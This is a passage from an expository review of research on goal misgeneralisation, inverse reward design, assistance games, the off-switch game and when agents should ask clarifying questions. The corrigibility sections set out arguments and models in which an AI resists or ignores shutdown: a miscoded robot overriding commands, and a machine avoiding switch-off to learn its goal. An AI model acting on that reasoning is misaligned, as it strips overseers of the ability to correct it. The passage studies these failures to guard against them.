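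Bao and colleagues observed that their agents acted without asking for confirmation after reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its behaviour. The benchmark rewarded agents for completing the task, whether or not they confirmed anything first. If the designers wanted confirmation, this is again misspecification, because the reward left it out. The agents did not always act without asking. When the researchers deleted an identifier from a simulated customer's message, one trained agent asked for it 76% of the time. It may have learned to ask mainly when it could not otherwise proceed.

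The following cases would help to tell the habits apart:

| What the agent faces | Literal rule | Always act | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words fit only B, but earlier messages show that the owner means A | Deletes B | Deletes either file | Deletes A or asks |
| The words fit both files, and earlier messages show that the owner means A | Has no basis for choosing | Deletes either file | Deletes A |
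| The words fit both files, and nothing else helps | Has no basis for choosing | Deletes either file | Asks or holds back |
| The words fit neither file | Reports that nothing fits | Deletes the nearest match | Works out which file the owner means, or asks |

These cases would show which rule an agent follows, but not whether that rule is a misgeneralised goal. To test that, researchers could train two copies of the same model. One copy would see only instructions whose literal and intended readings agree. The other would also see a few whose readings differ, with a reward for following the intended one. If literal reading is a misgeneralised goal, the first copy should become more literal than it was before training, and the extra examples should prevent this in the second.

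If the habit is to act, those extra examples should make little difference, because they also reward acting. Examples that reward asking or holding back should work better. A model that aims at whatever its grader will reward would follow neither rule consistently, since it would read instructions literally only when its grader does.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a related experiment with a different misleading clue. The language models' training data was correct throughout, but position was a spurious guide to the answer. The models learned to rely on position, and their behaviour also changed on data unlike the training data. Further training without the clue reversed the change, though unevenly. Correct data can therefore teach a language model a wrong rule. But relying on position is a much cruder rule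 than reading literally, and the result doesn't show that ordinary instruction training has this effect.

Liu and colleagues compared two prompts on 64 software and research tasks whose instructions left out important requirements. One prompt told the model to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing beyond it, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence of what the task required. Models scored 16 to 34 points higher with the second prompt than with the first. A short prompt can therefore change how these models read an instruction, which is evidence against literalism being a deeply fixed goal. The comparison doesn't show how the models would read instructions without either prompt.

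The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with an incomplete instruction than with a complete one, even when the models were told to treat the instruction as evidence. Most of the failures came from poor use of evidence. Agents fixed the reported instance of a problem and missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that would have settled the question. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. Many of these may be capability failures instead.

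On this evidence, literal reading may be a misgeneralised goal in agents trained heavily on complete instructions, but nobody has shown this in current language models. When an agent silently picks one of two files, the habit of acting explains its behaviour at least as well.

### Training on the cases that separate two goals

If a wrong goal survives because training rarely separates it from the right one, one remedy is to train on more cases where the two lead to different behaviour, but designers often don't know which cases these are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a way to find them automatically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

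In the main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in familiar situations but not in others. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing level, because a mouse that heads for the corner can do badly there.

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of mazes. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the mazes are distinguishing, always heading for the corner lowers the average by at most α. In practice, training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible average. If α is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, a mouse that always heads for the corner falls within that margin.

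In the paper's first theorem, β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment, and pursuing the proxy goal can lower the true-goal score by more than C on each of them. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is within ε of the best in training, optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and more than β × C below the best possible score on the true goal in deployment. With β at 0.9 and C at 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows that such a policy exists but does not show that training will find it.

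The alternative is to train the agent to minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the best score anyone could achieve in a level and the agent's own:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), taking the maximum over all policies π′

Here V(π, θ) is the expected score of policy π in level θ. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that heads for the corner has high regret whenever it could have reached cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. An adversary that searched for low scores instead could get stuck on mazes that nobody can solve, where regret is zero.

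The second theorem guarantees that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores within ε of the best possible on the true goal in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix, including one made up almost entirely of distinguishing levels.

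Real adversaries are imperfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several in three small grid worlds. They set the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix to 0% and to values from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents in the corner mazes learned the wrong goal unless the share was around 10%. In a world where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner mazes at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares.

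The most capable adversary could make small changes to levels it had already found, and knew the exact best score for each. Agents trained with it learned the right goal in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary usually had none to find, but a version that could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones still prevented the failure.

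The third world, in which the mouse collects keys to open chests, exposed a weakness in how the adversary estimates regret. Outside simple simulations, an adversary usually can't calculate the best possible score, so it has to use the best score the agent has achieved so far. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by chance, so the adversary underestimated the regret in the levels that mattered. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

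For an agent that follows instructions, a distinguishing level would be a folder in which the owner's words refer to B but the owner means A. A program could generate thousands of these. But the method also needs reliable rewards in such cases, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards may be wrong. In a simulated folder, the designer can decide that the owner meant A. With real users, an agent would often learn the most from instructions where the grader also has to guess what the user wanted.

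## Acting while uncertain about the intended goal

Better training cases help only if someone can reward the right behaviour in them. Often the only statement of the intended goal is an instruction or a reward function that may be incomplete. An agent can treat that statement as evidence about the intended goal, but it then has to act sensibly despite its remaining uncertainty.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

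*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that simply maximises the function may drive straight into it.

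Inverse reward design infers what Alice wanted from the function she wrote and the environment she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in that environment:

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as squares of grass crossed. φ counts those features in the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and w · φ is the candidate's score for that behaviour. A higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

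P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written. Without it, the posterior would favour candidates that give every behaviour a high score.

Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely candidates, which score a square of lava at +10, 0 and −10. The training environment contains no lava, so all three give the same score to any behaviour there, and each keeps its probability of 1/3. But Alice's function produces behaviour that avoids grass, and she would be unlikely to choose that function if a candidate that scored grass highly were correct. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure about grass but stays unsure about lava.

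This uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut crosses two squares of lava and saves time worth 4 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, just as a literal robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior. The shortcut's worst case is 4 − 20 = −16 compared with the detour, so the robot goes round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related approach that prefers actions whose reward varies little between the candidate reward functions.

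Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding the same features to every option can change which one has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which one has the highest expected reward. The best results came from comparing each option with the average behaviour in training, so that when the posterior is uninformative, the robot stays close to what Alice had in mind.

The experiment used grid maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, and 5% lava in testing. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, the cautious planner reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator for lava. The cautious planner still did much better than a literal robot when Alice's reward was based directly on those numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt,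 grass or target, because it often labelled some of the lava as a target.

The method extends the pragmatic reasoning of the Rational Speech Acts model to reward functions, with the designer as the speaker. Its practical drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. A clean-up agent tested only on temporary files and duplicates should leave encryption keys alone, but on a new system it might leave nearly everything alone. The method needs a list of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true reward, and it assumes that designers' mistakes are random rather than systematic.

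### Assistance games

Alice writes her reward function once and then leaves the robot to interpret it. An assistance game models a person and a robot who keep acting and learning from each other. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea under that longer name. The game has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
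- a rule giving the probability of each next state after both have acted
- a reward function R(state, human action, robot action; θ), where θ represents what the human wants
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, and a factor that discounts later rewards

The human sees θ at the start, but the robot does not. At each step both players act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot can therefore do well only by helping the human, and learning about θ lets it help better.

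The model corrects two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. First, the machine can adopt that reward function as its own, but a robot that watches a person make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Second, the ordinary method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who just makes coffee efficiently does little to teach the robot other useful things, such as where the spare filters are.

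A small example shows the value of teaching. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

Someone acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that θ is below 1/2 and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of a weak preference, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain about 4 in the second. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

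In simulations of a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots also learned more from demonstrations planned to teach than from demonstrations that earned the most reward. Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce this computation by an exponential factor. They could then solve larger games, in which the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching. The same framework can help an agent choose which questions to ask.

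### Why an uncertain machine might accept correction

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

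Suppose an agent wants to delete a group of files. It gives a probability of 90% to the deletion being worth +10 to the owner, and 10% to its being worth −40. If the owner always decides correctly, the expected values are:

- Act immediately: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5
- Switch itself off: 0
- Announce the deletion and wait: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is better by 4 points because the owner stops the deletion only when it would do harm. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that, with a human who always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

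Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the higher of the two.

People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

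0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−40) × e = 9 − 13e

which is more than 5 only if e is below about 31%. If the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is good, acting is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.3e, so the owner's error rate has to be below about 4%. An agent that is certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first sends the robot a signal about what they want.

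This is sometimes the right result. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But it also means an overconfident agent will resist correction it needs.

Making the agent doubt everything doesn't solve this problem. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. An agent that has no idea which files the owner wants deleted will mostly propose the wrong ones.

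### When the machine's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of games, a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. The robot is correctly uncertain about the human's preferences but never considers that its reward function might contain an error.

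A faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 to the average, so the human loses on average whatever they do. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates a higher expected payoff from ignoring it.

Suppose the designers instead program the robot to obey shutdown commands regardless of its calculations. The human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it begins the risky one. This earns 1 point with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the command isn't available, it will take that route. If the designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, a working robot will shut itself down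 too. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified component rather than on the whole model being correct.

A second objection, whose best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies even to a robot without programming errors. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out with an example. A machine considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It starts acting on the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. It then gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2.

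Suppose a compromise between these two functions would score 50 out of 100 on whichever is right, while people left to themselves would score 60. If those were the only options, the machine would prefer to let people switch it off. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knew which function was right, and then score nearly 100. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

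If one of the three functions is what people want, this may not be a disaster, because the machine ends up doing it very well. The danger arises when none of them is, because the machine then studies people, settles on the closest wrong one, and has nothing left to learn that would make it defer.

Making the machine believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people doesn't solve the problem. The machine defers to people only because it expects their behaviour to reflect that goal, and it can learn from any behaviour that does.

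Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the papers on assistance games. Russell replies that the machine becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers rule out the true one from the start. If they instead spread probability widely across possible goals, the machine would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. He adds that if the closest available goal differs from the true one by only 0.1%, people might still get 99.9% of the benefit. Continuing to observe is itself an action that people might object to, so he says the machine should let them veto it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

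Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any rule that people currently know how to write for learning human values to learn something far from them. With a perfect rule, people would have no need to switch the machine off, but it still wouldn't necessarily let them.

Russell's argument is convincing when the agent's model represents what the agent doesn't know about the goal. If an agent is unsure which backup to delete and the owner says "A", the agent has no further reason to wait, and the owner doesn't want it to. Carey and Yudkowsky are right about mistakes that the model leaves out, which are the ones people most need an off switch for. Uncertainty about the goal therefore can't replace a harness that blocks a deletion until the owner approves it, whatever the agent has concluded.

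It is also unclear how to give today's models this kind of uncertainty. As Astral Codex Ten points out, standard deep learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well and has no obvious place to insert a probability distribution over human goals. Russell replies that this is a limit of deep learning rather than of AI in general. Training can produce something similar for household tasks, where the MindZero helpers learned to list several goals with probabilities. That still falls well short of a machine whose behaviour always follows from such a list.

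### When a person cannot steer the robot

A robot can include the right goal among those it considers, reason correctly from its assumptions and still be impossible to steer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) demonstrate this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks. The person has placed the first block, the robot has put the second on top of it, and each has one block left. The goal is either an L, which needs one more block at the side and one more on top, or a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. Only the person knows which it is.

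The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has only one good move, which is to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the L has two equally good moves and should choose the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, then after seeing a block placed at the side it believes

P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

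If b is 0.2 and the person wants the wide shape, they get an L whether they place their block at the side or on top. Placing it at the side raises the robot's probability for the wide shape only to 1/3, so the robot still expects an L and completes it by putting its own block on top. Placing it on top rules out the wide shape, so the robot completes the L from the side.

This happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below 1/2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't raise it, since the formula already assumes the person never makes a bad move. Such a ceiling appears whenever every good move for one goal is also a good move for another.

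A pragmatic robot can get past the ceiling by considering how a person would choose a move if they expected the robot to interpret it. It first imagines the simpler robot described above, but one that sometimes picks the worse move. Let each correct block score +1 and each wrong one −1, and let the simpler robot choose moves with probabilities proportional to exp(expected score). With b at 0.2, it responds to a side block by placing its own at the side 34% of the time, and to a top block by placing its own at the side 88% of the time. The person's expected scores are then:

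| Person wants | Places block at side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The top block is the better move for someone who wants the L, because it leaves the simpler robot certain of the goal, and the side block is the better move for someone who wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a top block to mean the L and a side block to mean the wide shape. If it assumes that the person reliably picks the better move, it becomes certain of the goal after one block, whatever it believed before.

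The signal depends on the simpler robot's occasional mistakes. If that robot never made any, someone who wanted the L would score 2 with either move and would have no reason to prefer the top. As the imagined mistakes become rarer, the difference between the moves shrinks towards zero. A perfectly rational person would still act on a tiny difference, but real people might not notice it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible strategies in "action-separable" games, where no move is a best signal for more than one goal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves available to each player. They leave to later work the games where one move is a best signal for several goals, so the robot can only narrow down the person's goal.

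The same ceiling can arise with words. Suppose an owner who wants B deleted is equally likely to say "the old backup" or "the archive", while one who wants A deleted can only say "the old backup". If the agent's initial probability for A is b, hearing "the old backup" raises it to 2b/(1 + b). But an owner can type the file's name, so the ceiling is a bigger problem for robots that must infer goals from movements.

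### When people are not teaching

The pragmatic robot does well if people know how it will interpret them. Milli and Dragan proved that wrongly assuming someone is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming they aren't, and the block example shows how large the difference can be. The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape if one person in five wants the wide shape and the robot knows this.

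| Robot | Person chooses moves as signals | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expects signals | 100% | 60% |
| Assumes the person acts as if alone | 80% | 80% |

The robot in the bottom row always builds an L, which is right for four in five people. The pragmatic robot in the top row fails when someone who wants an L happens to place a block at the side, because it interprets the move as a signal for the wide shape. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of the people choose their moves as signals.

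Milli and Dragan tried to improve the robot by having it estimate how much each person was teaching, but this made no difference on their experimental data. They also found that a model that better predicts people's actions can lead the robot to worse conclusions about those people's goals. They suggested building robots that are easier for people to teach, even if those robots reason more simply.

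Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that pragmatic robots give people more control, whether or not the robot's model of the person is accurate. In the block example, someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from the simpler robot, but anyone can get either shape from the pragmatic one after learning what the moves mean. This argument is good for a robot that somebody uses every day and can correct easily, but weaker for an agent's first irreversible action for a new user, who has had no chance to learn how the agent interprets instructions. The block results also come from calculations with simulated people, while Milli and Dragan's robots performed poorly with real people.

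### Evidence for what nobody mentioned

People don't state or signal many of the things they care about, and an agent that optimises an incomplete objective can ruin what the objective leaves out. The world already contains some evidence about these things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase in the middle of a room is intact, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

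Their algorithm asks how likely a person with a given reward function w would have been to leave the world in its current state. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

P(current state | w) = Σ P(history | w), over all histories that end in the current state

It then finds the w that makes the current state most likely and adds it, weighted, to the person's stated reward. The researchers compared this method with taking the stated reward literally, with penalising any change to the starting state's features, and with penalising the loss of future options. The table shows which methods succeeded in five small simulated worlds.

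| Task | Literal | Penalise change | Penalise lost options | Infer from state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a toy train running | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no stated reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reach a door and keep the train powered, when the reward mentions only the door | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that the person never walked near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

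The robot that penalised change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In the apple task, only the new method inferred from two apples in a basket that somebody wanted apples picked. In the battery task, it inferred from one missing battery and a running train that the person wanted the train to run. It also inferred that the person disliked batteries, which fits the evidence almost equally well but could cause trouble elsewhere.

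The last row shows the main weakness. If the person had no reason to go near the vase, its survival is no evidence that they value it, so the robot walked through it. The same problem arises with files. An agent has good reason to keep B if the owner has deleted old backups every spring but always kept the ones labelled "archive". If the owner has never opened the folder, both files may have survived through neglect. The algorithm must also be told in advance how the world works and which features might matter, which is harder to do for a company's servers than for a room with a vase.

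An agent can also combine kinds of evidence that are each ambiguous alone. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A user guides the arm along a curved path and says "Stay away". The instruction doesn't specify what to avoid, and the user might have chosen the path to avoid the laptop, to stay close to the person or just to move in a curve. Together, the instruction and the path suggest that the user means "Stay away from the laptop".

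The system gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks for instructions that would explain why the two paths differ. A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction, such as the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. During training, the system randomly changes the numbers marked as irrelevant and penalises the learned reward function if its output changes. This works better than deleting those numbers, because the reward function can still use one that the language model marked as irrelevant by mistake.

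With clear instructions, the method needed on average 4.7 times less data than an earlier method that used language without this marking. On a real robot arm, it also chose better paths for preferences that were not in its training data. When instructions were ambiguous, the clarified versions included the right one 76.4% of the time, and clarifying the instructions before training improved results on new preferences.

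Those ambiguous instructions covered only six simple preferences, and Hwang and colleagues trained the reward functions on the clarifications from the most accurate of five attempts, so results in ordinary use would probably be somewhat worse. The language model was prompted to list every plausible clarification of each ambiguous instruction, but it returned an average of only 1.12. In most cases, the system had therefore settled on one reading before it began learning the reward, and when that reading was wrong, the right one was usually not on the list.

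## Deciding whether to ask a clarifying question

If an agent has used all the evidence within reach and is still unsure what the user wants, it can ask. But a question takes the user's time, and the answer may not change what the agent does. Whether to ask depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the result from learning something before acting.

### What an answer is worth

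Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from decision theory to language-model agents. Let b be the agent's current belief, meaning the probability P(θ) that it gives to each reading θ. The value of acting on that belief is the expected value of the best available action:

V(b) = max Σ P(θ) × U(θ, a), summed over the readings and maximised over the actions a

A question q can receive several answers y, and each would change the belief to a new one, b_y. The value of information is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

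VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

If answering a question burdens the user by c, the agent should ask the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, if that value is above zero. After each answer, it repeats the calculation with its updated belief, and it acts once no remaining question has a value above zero.

In the backup example, the agent gives A a probability of 3/4, and its best action without asking is to move A to the trash, which is worth 0.55. If the owner's answer is always right, the agent can permanently delete the correct file, which is worth 1. The answer is therefore worth 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and asking is worthwhile if the burden on the owner is less than 0.45. The table shows how this changes with the circumstances.

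| Situation | Best action without asking | Value of that action | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Move A to the trash | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A wrong deletion costs only 0.2 | Delete A permanently | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The agent is 95% sure of A | Move A to the trash | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| There is no trash folder | Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Suppose asking a question reduces the owner's payoff by 0.4. In the original example, asking leaves the owner with 1 − 0.4 = 0.60, slightly better than the 0.55 expected without asking. If a wrong deletion reduces the owner's payoff by only 0.2, deleting A at once is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.70, so the agent should not ask.

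Answers are also worth less when they can be wrong. If this owner names the wrong file one time in ten, permanent deletion is still too risky after the answer, so the agent should move the named file to the trash. That is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.76, which reduces the value of the question to 0.21.

According to Dong and colleagues, whether to ask depends on how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much effort the question takes. A confidence threshold accounts only for the ambiguity. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would ask about the backup regardless of whether the penalty for a wrong deletion was 20 or 0.2.

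The researchers compared the calculation with such thresholds, and with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without any tuning, the calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the designers still had to supply the payoffs and the penalty for asking a question, and a language model estimated the probabilities.

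### Informative questions that change nothing

A different approach is to ask the question that would most reduce the agent's uncertainty. Researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight. A question's information gain is the expected drop in entropy from its answer.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unhelpful clarifying question. An agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but would not help the agent choose. Asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

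Suppose the traveller is equally likely to prefer any of eight airlines, and equally likely to have a deadline that requires the early flight or a reason to want the late one. Asking about airlines removes 3 bits of uncertainty, and asking about the deadline removes 1. If the right flight is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the agent can expect 0.5 without asking and 1 after learning about the deadline. Learning the favourite airline leaves the expected value at 0.5, so that question has zero value even though it removes more uncertainty.

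### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built the calculation into a system called REVOIR. It treats a conversation as an assistance game, in which only the user knows the goal, and uses a language model to estimate every quantity it needs. One test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. REVOIR handles such a question as follows:

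1. The model proposes up to five things the user might mean. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and the system scales these ratings into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each possible meaning. The weighted average of these scores, minus any cost to the user of reading the answer, is the value of acting.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each possible meaning in mind, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average score, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
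4. The system asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

Suppose the weights are 0.7 for the 1947 film and 0.3 for the remake, and that a correct answer scores 1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected score of 0.7. If the user's reply would settle which film they mean and asking lowers the score by 0.2, asking has an expected score of 0.8, so REVOIR asks.

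This assumes that the conversation ends with the answer. If the user can instead reply "I meant the remake", acting also produces information, and REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt:

value of acting = value of first attempt + P(correction) × (value of second attempt − cost of correction)

REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, here 0.3. If a correction lowers the value by 0.2, as a question does, answering immediately is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, compared with 0.8 for asking. Answering is worth more because the 0.2 is subtracted only when the guess is wrong. This reasoning suits answers and drafts, which the user can correct, but not permanent deletions.

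REVOIR did change its behaviour in this way. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the most generous allowance for long messages, it asked an average of 5.6 questions when users could not correct it. When they could, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections. A version that maximised information gain asked 9.1 questions without corrections; with them, it asked 8.5 and received 1.7 corrections. Answer quality was similar, so REVOIR's main benefit was asking fewer questions. Without corrections, REVOIR scored 0.55 out of 1 and the information-gain version 0.54, compared with 0.49 for answering immediately and 0.62 for a model that had seen the reference answer.

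The other test took place in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares breakfast for people with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each method satisfied. "Familiar" users are those whose profiles were used to train the fine-tuned policy or given to REVOIR as examples.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
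|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | about 2 |
| Knows the user's preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. The fine-tuned policy satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The 56% for new users is the fairer figure, because the examples for familiar users included the user's own profile.

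This result depended both on the rule for asking and on keeping a separate probability for each preference, as these versions of REVOIR did. A version that used the same rule but weighed a few complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36% without examples, about the same as an agent with ordinary prompting. An agent can calculate the value of a question correctly and still choose badly if it has a poor list of possible readings.

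Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether ordinary reasoning models would work out on their own when to ask. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on the factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than considering whether they needed to ask. All three models are small, so the largest ones may behave differently.

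Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did surprisingly well without asking anything, because it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise long answers. For a factual question, covering every interpretation may well take less effort than asking.

With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR processed four to eight times as much text as a plain reasoning agent. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only because it leads to another. For example, learning that the owner keeps a written backup policy doesn't identify the file, but it lets the agent ask what the policy says.

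A language model played the user in both tests. Human judges agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 conversations, but when it rejected an answer, they agreed in only 8 of 18. Real users might therefore be easier to satisfy than the simulated ones.

### Training an agent to ask

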